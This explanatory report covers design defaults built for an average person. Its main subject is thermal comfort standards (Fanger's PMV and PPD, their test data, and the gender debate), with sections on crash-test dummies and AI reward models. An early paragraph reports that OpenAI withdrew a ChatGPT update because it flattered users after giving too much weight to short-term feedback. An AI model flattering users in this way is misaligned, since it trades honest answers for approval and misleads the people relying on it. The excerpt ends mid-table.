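# Defaults built for the average person: thermal comfort standards, crash-test dummies and AI reward models

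## Designing for an average person

A default is the setting, design or behaviour a person gets without asking for anything else, such as the temperature of an office, the force of an airbag or the tone of a chatbot. Designers often choose a default by measuring or polling many people, reducing the results to one reference user (a single body, vote or score) and tuning the product to that user. The procedure for reducing the results is called an aggregation rule. Taking the mean is the most familiar rule, but there are others, and they affect people differently.

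Engineers who plan office heating and cooling use comfort standards such as *Standard 55* (2023), from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and air conditioning, and its international counterpart, ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025). Both rely on the predicted mean vote (PMV), a calculated estimate of the average vote a group would give a room on a seven-point scale from cold to hot. Engineers aim for a PMV near the middle of the scale, and everyone in the room shares the same air.

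Cars sold in the United States must meet federal safety standards, some of which depend on readings from crash-test dummies. As of January 2023, the government's frontal and side tests used four adult dummies, two representing mid-sized men and two representing small women, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Buyers of every size use seat belts and airbags that engineers tested on those few dummies.

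Developers of AI assistants ask people which answers they prefer and use those judgements to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The assistant then learns to produce answers that score highly. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's account of the update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and conceded that "a single default can't capture every preference".

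In each case many people go in, one target (or a handful) comes out, and everybody gets the result.

### Why have a default at all

Designers work from an average person mostly because they have to make decisions before there are any users. An engineer sizes an office's cooling plant before anyone has rented the space. ASHRAE therefore gives methods for finding conditions that a large share of occupants will accept at a given level of clothing and a given metabolic rate (the heat a body produces per square metre of skin). The designer chooses both values for the future occupants.

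A chatbot interacts directly with its user but usually knows little about them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public rulebook for its models, describes a default as the assistant's "best guess" when nobody has stated a preference. The argument for defaults is that people can anticipate what the assistant will do without writing instructions every time. Users can override many of these defaults by asking, whereas drivers cannot choose the dummy used to crash-test their car.

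Adding more body types to a crash-test programme also raises its cost, because it requires more equipment and more tests, each of which uses up a car and takes up the time of a dummy and a crew. Polly Trottenberg, then US deputy transportation secretary, told Good Morning America that the newer, more advanced dummies cost roughly $1 million each and that the prototypes had not been durable enough or able to replicate results.

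In cars, the strongest pressure towards a fixed reference user came from a lawsuit. Around 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, ordered carmakers to fit protection that works without any action by the occupant, which in practice meant airbags. Carmakers had to show that it worked using a dummy that followed an engineering society's recommended practice. They sued, and in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972) the Sixth Circuit ruled for them on the dummy. The dummy's specification allowed the neck to be very stiff, very flexible or anything in between, and neck stiffness changes the forces that instruments record in the head. The specification was similarly loose about the chest and head. Two dummies could both meet it and give different readings, so a carmaker whose car passed its own test could not be sure it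 would pass the government's.

The court held that a lawful test must give identical results when repeated under identical conditions, and that compliance must be based on instrument readings, not on anyone's opinion. The carmakers had also complained that the dummy was a poor predictor of what happens to human beings, but the judges found no need to decide that point.

*The Process of Evalution and Documentation of Crash Test Dummies*, by Rhule, Rhule and Donnelly, reports that NHTSA issued much more detailed specifications in 1973 and that the first dummy to enter the regulations was a mid-sized man. Any later candidate has needed a full set of engineering drawings, calibration tests, and evidence that it survives repeated crashes, gives consistent readings and responds as a human body would. If a part fails late in the process, engineers may have to change it and repeat much of the earlier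 testing. These demands partly explain why there are so few dummies.

But none of this favours one body over another. Once someone had specified a mid-sized female dummy, a court could enforce a test that used it as easily as one that used a mid-sized male dummy.

### Daniels and the average airman

The best-known evidence against designing for the average person is a short US Air Force technical note, *The "Average Man"?* (Daniels, 1952). Daniels used a 1950 survey of flying personnel to count how many of 4,063 men were average on ten body dimensions at once.

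Gilbert Daniels defined "average" generously, counting a man as average on a dimension if his measurement fell within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean (the standard deviation measures how spread out the values are). He rounded the limits to the nearest centimetre. For height, this gave a band 4 cm wide, centred close to 176 cm. On most dimensions, a quarter to a third of the men qualified. For neck circumference, 42% did, because necks vary so little that rounding to whole centimetres widened the band considerably.

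Daniels then applied the dimensions one at a time, discarding every man outside the band at each step. The last column below, calculated from the note's counts, shows how many men would have remained if the ten dimensions were independent of each other.

| Dimension | Men in the average band, of 4,063 | Men left after this step | Expected if dimensions were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
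| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

Nobody was average on all ten dimensions. If a share *p* of people is average on any one dimension, and the dimensions are unrelated, the share that is average on *k* of them is *p* to the power *k*. With the shares in Daniels's data, that comes to about three men in a million for ten dimensions. The actual elimination was slower because body measurements are correlated. A man with a big chest tends to have a big waist, for example, so 28 men were left after five dimensions instead of the six that chance alone predicts.

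A person's distance from the mean grows with the number of dimensions measured. A typical person is about one standard deviation from the mean on one dimension, but about √10, or 3.2, standard deviations from it on ten unrelated dimensions taken together. Almost no one is near the mean on all ten, even though most people are near it on any one. Daniels also checked 100 measurements on one of the two men who had lasted nine rounds, and only 62 fell in the middle 40% of the population.

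Seventy years later, *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US Army personnel and none of 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe were average on all ten dimensions. Both studies found such people to be very rare, but the exact count depends on the width of the band and the number of dimensions, and Daniels admitted that any definition of "approximately average" is arbitrary. The three soldiers were all men. No woman in the Army sample was average on all of the first six measurements, which is unsurprising because about two-thirds of the sample was male, so the pooled mean was closer to the men's.

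The ten dimensions in Daniels's note were useful for designing clothes. Daniels mentions cockpits only in an aside, saying that dimensions chosen for cockpit layout would have given much the same result. The note doesn't mention crashes, but people often retell the study as a story in which planes crashed because designers had built cockpits for an average pilot. Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeat a version of this story.

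Daniels counted how many men were average but did not measure how badly anything fitted the rest, so the finding does not show that a design for the average man would fit most men badly. A man whose arms are 3 cm longer than the mean may be comfortable in a standard jacket. If a designer must pick one point, the mean still has the smallest total squared distance to everyone, even if few people are close to it. The finding is a stronger argument against picking a single point than against picking the mean. It also matters less when a design depends on only one dimension. Many people want a room close to the average preferred temperature, but bodies differ in dozens of ways at once, and so do tastes in answers (length, tone, caution, politics).

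Daniels recommended designing for a range. A doorway as high as the average man is tall would make about half of the men stoop, while one 6 feet 1 inch high would clear 95% of them. The average is a bad height for a doorway because a tall man can hit his head on a low one, whereas extra headroom does a short man no harm.

### Who bears the error

Choosing a thermostat setting is harder than choosing a doorway size, because the setting can be either too warm or too cold. Suppose the people in an office answer a survey honestly, and 70% want 20 °C while 30% want 26 °C. Somebody still has to choose one setting for all of them.

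| Rule | Setting | Error for the 70% | Error for the 30% | Average error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all preferences | 21.8 °C | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Majority's choice | 20 °C | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| Smallest worst error | 23 °C | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

Each rule minimises a different measure of error. The majority's choice has the lowest average error, the mean has the lowest average squared error (squaring penalises large misses more heavily), and 23 °C leaves nobody more than three degrees from what they want. Every row uses the same survey data, but the smaller group's error ranges from three degrees to six depending on the rule.

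Whether the compromise of 23 °C is kind to people also depends on how far from their ideal temperature they can tolerate. If they tolerate two degrees, 23 °C satisfies nobody, while each of the other two settings satisfies 70%. If they tolerate three degrees, 23 °C satisfies everyone. This matters because real standards tend to count satisfied people instead of adding up degrees of deviation. In an amendment to its comfort standard, ASHRAE (2022) defined a satisfactory thermal environment as one that more than 80% of occupants find satisfactory. With a two-degree tolerance, no single temperature in this office could meet that definition. Even in a building that does meet it, up to a fifth of the people inside may be uncomfortable.

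In this report, a minority is a group whose needs differ from the reference user's and which had little influence on how that reference was set. Because the definition depends on influence rather than size, a minority can be as large as half the population. Women are a minority in two of the three cases, crash testing and office temperature. The first dummy in the US rules represented a man, and in January 2023 none of the four adult dummies represented a woman of average size. Critics say the body-heat figures usually used in the office comfort formula are based on an average man, although ASHRAE disputes their reading. With AI assistants, the minority varies by question, since the people outvoted on humour may not be the ones outvoted on politics.

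The thermostat example applies fairly well to AI answers, because both involve preferences that people can report. It applies only loosely to cars, because nearly all drivers want to avoid serious injury and differ instead in what their bodies can withstand. The male dummy's size comes from the median height and weight of American men, not from anyone's opinion. Making an office warmer for some people also makes it less comfortable for others, but better seat belts and stronger vehicle structures can protect large and small occupants together, and GAO credits dummies with helping to bring about such improvements for everyone.

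### Three ways to fail

A default built for the average person can serve some group badly for at least three different reasons, and these call for different fixes.

The designers may have measured the wrong people. A mean taken only from men is not the correct mean for an office of men and women, and the solution is a better sample. When *Energy Consumption in Buildings and Female Thermal Demand*, a paper in *Nature Climate Change*, criticised ASHRAE's standard, ASHRAE understood the criticism to be about sampling. Bjarne Olesen, an ASHRAE board member, replied in *Building Design+Construction* that the basic comfort research had used more than 1,000 subjects, half of them women, which is a good answer to that complaint.

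A larger or more diverse sample makes the average more accurate without bringing it any closer to the people far from it. In the office above, the survey reached everyone, but the 30% were still too cold under all three rules, by three to six degrees. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and the company used the rankings to revise a single set of defaults. It acknowledged that on some disagreements "no single default will satisfy everyone". Possible repairs for this problem are another aggregation rule, several targets instead of one, or a product that adjusts to the person using it.

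A default may also be reasonable but badly applied. A building manager can chill an office well below what the comfort standard recommends, and changing the formula would not fix that. GAO lists the dummies' seating positions and the speeds of the test crashes as limitations separate from the dummies' shape. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback in its flattering update. That is a fault in how the company used its users' votes, and polling a more representative set of users would not obviously have fixed it.

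## How votes about warmth became a standard for rooms

The Danish engineer P. O. Fanger, whose book *Thermal Comfort* came out in 1970, developed the predicted mean vote. The seven answers on its scale are cold (-3), cool (-2), slightly cool (-1), neutral (0), slightly warm (+1), warm (+2) and hot (+3).

### From a room to a vote

Fanger's equation needs six inputs. Four describe the room: air temperature, air speed, humidity and mean radiant temperature, which is roughly the average temperature of the surrounding walls, windows, floor and ceiling. According to TU Delft's course text *Thermal Comfort Reader Comfort and Health in Buildings*, someone sitting in office clothes is comfortable when the air and the surfaces are both at 22 °C, but if the surfaces average 10 °C, the air has to be at 30 °C.

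The other two inputs describe the person. Engineers measure clothing in clo and metabolic rate in met. A winter business suit is about 1 clo, and a short-sleeved shirt with trousers is about 0.5. One met is 58.2 watts per square metre of skin, about the heat a person produces when sitting quietly.

ASHRAE's *Thermal Comfort*, a chapter of the society's engineering handbook, sets out the calculation. It starts from the metabolic rate, which determines the skin temperature and sweat rate at which people at that level of activity tend to be comfortable. For someone sitting quietly, these are about 34 °C and no sweat. The calculation then estimates how fast a body in that state would lose heat in the given room through its clothes, by evaporation from the skin and by breathing. Subtracting this loss from the heat the body produces gives the imbalance, L, in watts per square metre. A positive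 L means the body produces more heat than it can lose while staying comfortable.

The body in this calculation is hypothetical. In a cold room, a real person's blood vessels narrow and their skin cools, which slows heat loss. Fanger treated L as a measure of how hard the body has to work to make such adjustments, and assumed that the harder it works, the colder or warmer people feel.

The last step converts watts into votes, with M standing for the metabolic rate in watts per square metre:

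PMV = (0.303 · e^(-0.036M) + 0.028) · L

For people sitting quietly, the bracketed term is 0.065, so an imbalance of about 15 watts per square metre moves the average vote by one point. At 1.6 met the term is 0.039, and a one-point change takes about 26 watts per square metre.

Fanger could calculate L from physics and physiology, but he had to derive the bracket from people's votes. Roelofsen, Jansen and Vink (2021), in *A larger statistical basis and a wider application area of the PMV*, retraced how he did it. Experiments at four activity levels each gave one value for how fast the average vote changed with L near neutral. The four values seemed to fall and then rise again as activity increased. Fanger thought a steady fall more likely and drew an exponential curve through the value for seated people, because that value came from far more subjects. Roelofsen and colleagues also noticed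 that at one level, 93 watts per square metre, Fanger had apparently used the line fitted to men's votes and left out the women's.

### From a vote to a share of dissatisfied people

An average vote of zero is compatible with half the room being too hot and the other half too cold. Fanger therefore added a second formula, for the predicted percentage dissatisfied:

PPD = 100 - 95 · e^(-0.03353·PMV⁴ - 0.2179·PMV²)

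The formula gives the same PPD for a cold PMV and an equally warm one, because both powers of PMV are even. When PMV is zero, the exponential equals 1 and PPD is 100 - 95 = 5%. At any other PMV, the exponential is smaller and PPD is higher, so the formula cannot give less than 5% for any room.

The 5% comes from the votes that Fanger fitted. *A New Correlation Between Predicted Mean Votes (PMV) and Predicted Percentages of Dissatisfied (PPD)* (Mayer, 1997) reprinted them. At 25.6 °C, the average vote of 144 people was almost exactly neutral. But only 57.5% of them chose "neutral", while 18.1% chose "slightly cool" and 18.8% "slightly warm". The remaining 5.6% voted at least two points from neutral, and Fanger counted them as dissatisfied. At 24.4 °C the figure was 3.8%, so 5% is a smoothed value and some raw results lie below it.

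A simple model closely reproduces the formula. In it, individual votes follow a normal curve centred on PMV, with a standard deviation of 0.77 points, and any vote more than 1.5 points from neutral rounds to "cool", "warm" or something stronger.

| PMV | PPD from Fanger's formula | Share dissatisfied under the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 26.1% | 25.7% |
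| 2 | 76.8% | 74.3% |

In this model, the 5% minimum consists of the people in the two tails of the curve, who are too cold or too warm. Changing the thermostat shifts the curve without changing its width, so making fewer people too cold makes more people too warm, and vice versa.

These are probably much the same people from one day to the next. ASHRAE cites an experiment in which Fanger measured each subject's preferred temperature on four different days under identical conditions and found a standard deviation of only about 0.6 °C. The spread of 0.77 points on the scale corresponds to roughly 2 °C of room temperature for people sitting still, though some of it must come from people using words like "cool" differently.

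The 5% also depends on which answers Fanger counted as dissatisfaction, because the people in Fanger's data reported only how warm they felt. Mayer used experiments in which about 100 people said directly whether they were dissatisfied because of cold, and found that dissatisfaction was lowest, at about 15%, on the slightly warm side of neutral. Many who voted only "slightly cool" were evidently dissatisfied. If "slightly cool" had counted as dissatisfied in Fanger's data, the figure at 25.6 °C would have been 23.7% instead of 5.6%. Mayer's subjects were taking part in research on draughts, which may have made them more likely to complain of cold, and Mayer conceded that more subjects would be desirable. It is safer to read the 5% as the share of people who feel distinctly warm or cool in a neutral room than as the share who dislike the temperature.

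### Who voted

Most of the votes came from students at Kansas State University. *Thermal Comfort in Passive Solar Buildings* (Rubin, 1982) summarises the experiments, in which Ralph Nevins's team tested 720 students, half men and half women, in groups of ten. Each group experienced one of 72 combinations of nine temperatures, from 18.9 to 27.8 °C, and eight humidities. After half an hour in a waiting room, the students put on a standard cotton uniform with about 0.5 clo of insulation and spent three hours in a chamber, where most of them read, studied or played cards. They voted after the first hour and every half hour after that.

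Preston McNall's team ran the equivalent experiment for active people. Another 420 students, again half of them women, walked up and down two nine-inch steps, with rests of different lengths to produce three levels of activity. Fanger repeated the seated experiment in Denmark with 128 students and 128 elderly people.

Accounts of the model differ on how many subjects it was based on. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues give 1,396, while the votes Mayer reprinted come from 1,296 people. Both totals appear to be correct, because Fanger used different sets of people for the two formulas. Roelofsen and colleagues report that he used some results from a later Kansas experiment by Frederick Rohles for PPD but not for PMV. Rohles tested 1,600 students, 80 at each temperature. The vote table also has 80 people at each of its four hottest temperatures, which Nevins never tested, so presumably 320 of the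 people in the table came from Rohles's study.

| Group | Counted for PMV | Counted for PPD |
|---|---|---|
| Nevins: seated students, Kansas | 720 | 720 |
| McNall: active students, Kansas | 420 | none |
| Fanger: students, Denmark | 128 | 128 |
| Fanger: elderly people, Denmark | 128 | 128 |
| Rohles: seated students in the hottest rooms, Kansas | none | 320 |
| Total | 1,396 | 1,296 |

The Kansas figures confirm Bjarne Olesen's point that half the subjects were women, and ASHRAE says Fanger also used equal numbers of men and women. Fanger found that the difference between the temperatures men and women preferred was too small to matter to an engineer. ASHRAE's explanation is that women produce somewhat less heat but also lose slightly less, because their skin is cooler and they evaporate less moisture. ASHRAE suggests that when women prefer warmer rooms in practice, lighter clothing may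 be part of the reason.

Age is a more obvious gap. About 91% of the people whose votes PMV is based on were students and the other 9% were elderly, so hardly any were the age of a mid-career office worker. ASHRAE responds that later studies, of groups with mean ages from 21 to 84, found no difference in preferred temperature. It adds that people who prefer the same temperature may still differ in how much a colder one bothers them.

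All of these people were also dressed alike and had no control over the room. This was good experimental practice, but conditions in most offices are different.

### One office, two metabolic rates

The designer of an office can specify the air temperature but has to guess what the occupants will be doing. The table below shows how much that guess matters, using Fanger's full heat-balance equations for an office with air and walls at 24.1 °C, 50% humidity, an air speed of 0.1 metres per second and clothing of 0.6 clo. Only the metabolic rate changes, from 1.2 met (light desk work) to 1.0 met (sitting quietly). Heat flows are rounded and given in watts per square metre of skin.

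| | 1.2 met | 1.0 met |
|---|---|---|
| Heat produced | 69.8 | 58.2 |
| Lost through clothing, by convection and radiation | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| Lost as moisture seeping through the skin | 11.4 | 11.7 |
| Lost by sweating | 4.9 | 0 |
| Lost by breathing | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Imbalance, L | 0.1 | -7.5 |
| PMV | 0.0 | -0.5 |
| PPD | 5% | 10% |
| Temperature at which PMV would be zero | 24.1 °C | 25.5 °C |

Lowering the metabolic rate by one-sixth raises the neutral temperature by 1.4 °C and, if the room temperature stays the same, doubles the predicted share of dissatisfied people. The less active group produces almost twelve watts less heat, but loses only nearly five watts less by not sweating. It also loses slightly more heat through its clothes, because in the model less active people have warmer skin when they are comfortable.

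Larger changes in activity have larger effects. In the same clothing, the neutral temperature is 22.2 °C at 1.6 met and about 16 °C at 2.7 met, the most strenuous of the Kansas step exercises, according to Roelofsen and colleagues' figures. A wrong metabolic rate therefore gives a wrong answer even if the formula is perfect, which is why the dispute over women's metabolic rates matters for offices.

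### Tests in real buildings

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) is the largest field test of the formula. It used a database of more than 50 field studies from around the world, in which people reported how warm they felt while researchers measured the conditions. Of those votes, 56,771 had enough information to calculate PMV. Rounded to the nearest point on the scale, PMV matched the person's vote 34% of the time. The average error was 1.02 points, and PMV explained 8% of the variation between votes.

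PMV did worst at the cold end of the scale, where its predictions of "cool" were right 11% of the time and its predictions of "cold" 7%. Picking one of the seven answers at random would be right 14% of the time. Always guessing "neutral" would have been right 41% of the time, more often than PMV overall, because 23,035 of the votes were "neutral".

The usual reply is that PMV is meant to predict the mean vote of a large group, not an individual's vote, and that people in the same room disagree. This is a fair objection to the 34%. Even if PMV were exactly right about every group, and people varied around it as in the normal-curve model above, only about 49% of the people in a neutral room would vote "neutral", and the average error would be around 0.6 points. In Cheung and colleagues' data, predictions of "neutral" were right 43% of the time, not far below that 49%, although the average error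 was larger, at 0.93 points.

But Cheung and colleagues also tested group means. They sorted the votes by what PMV had predicted, averaged each set, and fitted a line:

observed mean vote = 0.41 · PMV + 0.16

A perfect formula would have a slope of 1. With a slope of 0.41, people in rooms with a PMV of +2 ("warm") vote +1.0 on average, and people in rooms with a PMV of -2 ("cool") vote -0.7. The formula is about right for neutral rooms but greatly exaggerates how warm or cool people feel as conditions move away from neutral.

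Some of that shortfall may come from the data. Field researchers usually have to estimate clothing and activity, and random errors in a predictor flatten any line fitted to it. Each group also combined people from many buildings rather than people sharing a room. Measurement error can't explain the whole shortfall, though, because a milder version of the same problem appears in the laboratory. Roelofsen and colleagues compared PMV with Rohles's 1,600 students, whose clothing and activity the experimenters controlled. The students' average vote rose by 0.27 points per degree, whereas PMV rises by about 0.35.

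Cheung and colleagues think the largest cause is that people in real buildings adapt by changing their clothes, opening a window or adjusting their expectations. The slope was 0.53 in air-conditioned buildings and 0.37 in naturally ventilated ones, where people usually have more ways to adapt. Individual predictions were least accurate in homes (25%). Even so, air-conditioned offices in temperate climates, the buildings the standards are mainly meant for, had a slope of only 0.47.

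The predictions of dissatisfaction were too high in cool conditions and too low in neutral ones. Where PMV predicted "cool" or "cold", about three-quarters of people called the conditions acceptable. Where it predicted "neutral", about a quarter called them unacceptable, against a forecast of 5%. Cheung and colleagues attributed most of the error to PMV rather than the PPD curve. When they replaced PMV with people's actual votes, the curve's forecast at neutral was within one percentage point. The comparison is slightly inexact because the database records whether people found conditions acceptable, while PPD predicts dissatisfaction.

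These results suggest that engineers who trust PMV when setting a thermostat will use energy to keep rooms within a narrower range of temperatures than most people need. They will also believe that almost nobody is dissatisfied in a room at PMV zero, when the true figure may be one person in four.

### How the number becomes a rule

According to TU Delft, an earlier edition of ISO 7730, the international standard, turned the formula for votes into a rule by setting limits on the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied (PPD). It graded rooms A for a PPD below 6%, B for 6 to 10% and C for 10 to 15%. Under the formula, those limits correspond to a predicted mean vote (PMV) within about 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 of zero.

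In the office calculated above, with people at 1.2 met, category A requires staying within 0.7 °C of the neutral temperature, and category B within about 1.8 °C. Category A requires more precision than the method can provide. If the occupants' true metabolic rate is 1.0 met instead of 1.2, the calculated neutral temperature is off by 1.4 °C, twice the category A tolerance, and a building calculated to meet category A will fail to meet it when occupied.

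After a project to choose among models of thermal sensation, ASHRAE adopted PMV for its Standard 55, together with an American index called ET*, which combines temperature and humidity. In the 2013 edition, the edges of the comfort zone lie where a typical person would feel half a point warmer or cooler than neutral. Fanger's formula, PPD, predicts that 90% of people would be satisfied there. The standard's target is only 80%, because it allows for another 10% being dissatisfied with discomfort in one part of the body, from things like draughts, cold floors or a hot ceiling. PMV doesn't account for these because it treats the body as a single object in a uniform room. The 2017 edition kept PMV, but according to Cheung and colleagues, ASHRAE removed PPD because field studies had found it only weakly related to actual dissatisfaction.

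ISO kept both indices when it published a new edition of ISO 7730 in September 2025. The standard applies to "healthy men and women". The main changes ISO lists are that it corrected the computer program that calculates PMV and deleted the PMV lookup tables and "sections of the text (long-term evaluations, adaptation and diversity)".

The introduction to the new edition of ISO 7730 describes ethnic, national and geographical differences as important, especially in spaces without heating or cooling. For guidance on them, it refers readers to two clauses of ISO/TR 23663, a companion technical report that informs readers but sets no requirements. It refers readers to ISO 28803 for people with special requirements, such as those with physical disabilities. An engineer who opens only ISO 7730 will therefore find the method for the average person but will have to look elsewhere for advice on anyone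 else.

### The adaptive model

The main alternative to Fanger's model is the adaptive comfort model, which is based on what people in real buildings find comfortable and does not calculate their heat balance. *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years* (de Dear, Akimoto and colleagues, 2013) describes the shift towards it as one of the main changes in the field over that period.

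The model assumes that people who are uncomfortable do something about it, and that what they wear and expect depends on the weather. It therefore predicts the comfortable indoor temperature from the outdoor one. TU Delft gives the version in ASHRAE's standard for naturally ventilated buildings:

comfortable temperature = 0.31 · mean outdoor temperature + 17.8 °C

When the outdoor temperature averages 10 °C, the formula gives 20.9 °C indoors, and at 30 °C it gives 27.1 °C. ASHRAE expects 90% of people to accept any temperature within a little over two degrees of the result. The formula doesn't include clothing, humidity or metabolic rate. It applies only where outdoor temperatures are between 10 and 33 °C and people are doing sedentary work, are free to change their clothes and can open windows, which rules out sealed, air-conditioned offices.

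Fanger had experimental evidence against the idea that people get used to different temperatures. He tested people who had just flown to Copenhagen from the tropics, workers who had spent at least a year in cold meat-packing rooms, and winter swimmers. All three groups preferred nearly the same temperature as everyone else. These results can be reconciled with the adaptive model. Fanger measured what people prefer when they wear a set outfit and somebody else adjusts the room for them, while the adaptive model describes what they accept when they can dress and behave as they like.

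Fanger and a colleague, Jørn Toftum, later proposed a partial concession for warm climates. They multiplied PMV by an "expectancy factor" below 1 for buildings without air conditioning, arguing that people there expect less. Cheung and colleagues point out that their own slope of 0.41 is close to the factor proposed for tropical climates. Since only 19% of their records came from the tropics, they suggest that a similar correction might be needed everywhere. Their data don't fully support the adaptive account either. In tropical offices, PMV performed equally well with and without air conditioning, which is not what that account would predict.

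The adaptive model is also a default built for the average person. Researchers fitted its line to data from hundreds of buildings, and it gives one target temperature for everybody inside. Versions fitted to a single region have different lines (the one for Belgium and the Netherlands is almost flat at outdoor temperatures below 12.5 °C), but they are averages too. The model does change how far a person can depart from the target without being uncomfortable, because it assumes an openable window and no dress code. Neither model makes a separate prediction for someone who is always colder than their colleagues, whereas a personal comfort model fitted to that person's own votes would.

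## Who is uncomfortable in a standard office

The best-known complaint about PMV is about the metabolic rate that engineers enter for the people in the room. In *Energy Consumption in Buildings and Female Thermal Demand* (2015), Boris Kingma and Wouter van Marken Lichtenbelt argued that the standard values describe an average man and may overestimate women's metabolic rate by up to 35%. That man is 40 years old and weighs 70 kg, according to *Here's Why Your Office May Be Too Hot or Cold* (Koch, 2015). If the value is too high, the calculation includes heat that women don't produce and recommends a room that is too cold for them.

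The Phys.org news report *Researchers suggest office thermostat settings biased against women* (2015) describes the experiment behind the paper. Sixteen young women in T-shirts and sweatpants did light office work, such as typing emails, in a chamber that measured the oxygen they took in and the carbon dioxide they breathed out. Their average metabolic rate was 20 to 32% below the values engineers typically use. The usual tables put light office work at 1.0 to 1.2 met, so the range probably comes from comparing one measurement with both values. A measured rate of about 0.8 met would be 20% below the lower value and about 33% below the higher one.

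In a commentary published alongside the paper, Joost van Hoof of Fontys University pointed out that sixteen people is a small sample. The researchers also tested no men under the same conditions, which they acknowledged in an interview cited by Architect Magazine's *Reframing the Battle of the Thermostats*. The experiment therefore can't show whether the standard values are too high only for women or for everyone.

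### What survives if half the voters were women

Most of the votes behind PMV (predicted mean vote) came from students, half of them women. The Phys.org report is therefore wrong about the votes when it says that PMV came from a study of mostly middle-aged men. REHVA, the federation of European heating and ventilation associations, pointed this out in a reply to Kingma and van Marken Lichtenbelt and published the results by sex. Everyone in these experiments sat still in clothing with an insulation value of about 0.6 clo.

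| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred temperature, Kansas and Danish experiments combined (488 of each sex) | 25.4 °C | 25.8 °C |
| Preferred temperature, later Danish experiment (32 of each sex) | 25.0 °C | 25.1 °C |
| Skin temperature when comfortable, later Danish experiment | 33.6 °C | 33.4 °C |
| Moisture lost when comfortable, later Danish experiment, per square metre of skin | 19.5 g an hour | 16.6 g an hour |

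For these conditions, Fanger's comfort equation gives 25.6 °C, halfway between the men's 25.4 °C and the women's 25.8 °C. So an error in the assumed metabolic rate can cancel out. An engineer who enters 1.0 met for everyone sitting still in an office will get the temperature that suited a half-female group, even if the women's true rate is different, such as 0.9 met.

Using the women's measured metabolic rate would make the prediction worse. With 0.8 met in place of 1.0, Fanger's equations raise the neutral temperature by 2.4 °C, from 25.5 to 27.9 °C, but the women in the chambers wanted at most 0.4 °C more than the men. The equations go wrong because they treat a low metabolic rate as a sign of low activity, and less active people are comfortable with warmer skin. In the later Danish experiment, the women's cooler skin and smaller moisture loss reduced their heat loss by roughly 3 watts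 per square metre, which is enough to offset a metabolic rate 5% below the men's, but not one 20% below.

The claim still stands for the step from sitting still to working. The seated volunteers were not doing office work, so their votes do not test the tables' value for it. Nomoto, Hisayama and colleagues (2021), in *Indirect calorimetry of metabolic rate in college-age Japanese subjects*, trace the standard values to measurements of European and North American men and warn that they may be too high for modern Japanese people, especially women. If an engineer enters 1.2 met for staff who are no more active than the people in the chambers, the recommended temperature will be 1.4 °C too low, as calculated earlier, and the men in that office will be too cold as well as the women.

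The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggested. Maastricht University's *Energy-efficient buildings by taking into account female metabolism* acknowledges that the standard draws on the measured comfort of both men and women. Its abstract presents the new model as supporting the standard for the population as a whole, with the advantage of also making predictions for subgroups. Kingma later told National Geographic, in *Are women really more sensitive to cold?*, that the differences between the sexes are fairly subtle, their preferences overlap hugely, and clothing and activity matter more than metabolism. REHVA overstates its case when it says that metabolic rate is not an input to a heat balance, because Fanger's calculation starts from it.

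### Offices colder than the standard recommends

In *Overcooling of offices reveals gender inequity in thermal comfort*, Parkinson, Schiavon and colleagues (2021) analysed 38,851 survey answers from 435 US office buildings. They found that 38% of people were dissatisfied with the temperature, nearly twice the 20% that the standard allows. Women were 1.8 times as likely as men to be dissatisfied, which is odd if men and women prefer nearly the same temperature.

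The 1.8 is a ratio of odds (the number dissatisfied divided by the number satisfied), which looks larger than the difference in percentages when complaints are common. If men and women answered in about equal numbers, it means roughly 45% of women were dissatisfied, and so were 31% of men.

Parkinson and colleagues also report that dissatisfied women were over three times as likely as dissatisfied men to feel too cold in summer. Men made 24% of the summer complaints about cold, or about one for every three from women. But nearly two-thirds of the dissatisfied people were women, so per person, dissatisfied women made a little under twice as many of these complaints as dissatisfied men.

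Their explanation is that many American offices are too cold in summer by the standard's criteria. ASHRAE's comfort range is about 1.5 °C warmer in summer than in winter, because people wear lighter clothes. REHVA cites a 2009 study of 100 office buildings whose average temperature was 22.9 °C in summer and 23.4 °C in winter, the reverse of what the standard recommends. The usual European summer range is 23 to 26 °C.

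Operators overcool buildings for several reasons. Air conditioning removes moisture by chilling the air, so in humid places it often delivers air colder than people want. Some systems work badly below full load, and some managers set the thermostat too low. REHVA adds that energy is cheap and that a cold building can be a sign of prestige. Parkinson and colleagues also partly blame PMV, which exaggerates discomfort in warm rooms and so gives designers a reason to cool them.

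Overcooling would bother women more than men even if both had the same ideal temperature. REHVA reports a meta-analysis in which women were 1.74 times as likely as men to express dissatisfaction, almost the same ratio as in the American survey. Most of the studies behind it found no significant difference in neutral temperature, but women were more sensitive to temperatures that departed from the ideal, especially cool ones.

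REHVA favors clothing as the explanation for the difference, arguing that women dress for summer while many men keep their suits on. The table below compares the size of each possible cause's effect. Its PMV figures use the same room conditions as the earlier office calculation.

| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Women's and men's preferred temperatures in the chambers, in the same clothes | 0.1 to 0.4 °C |
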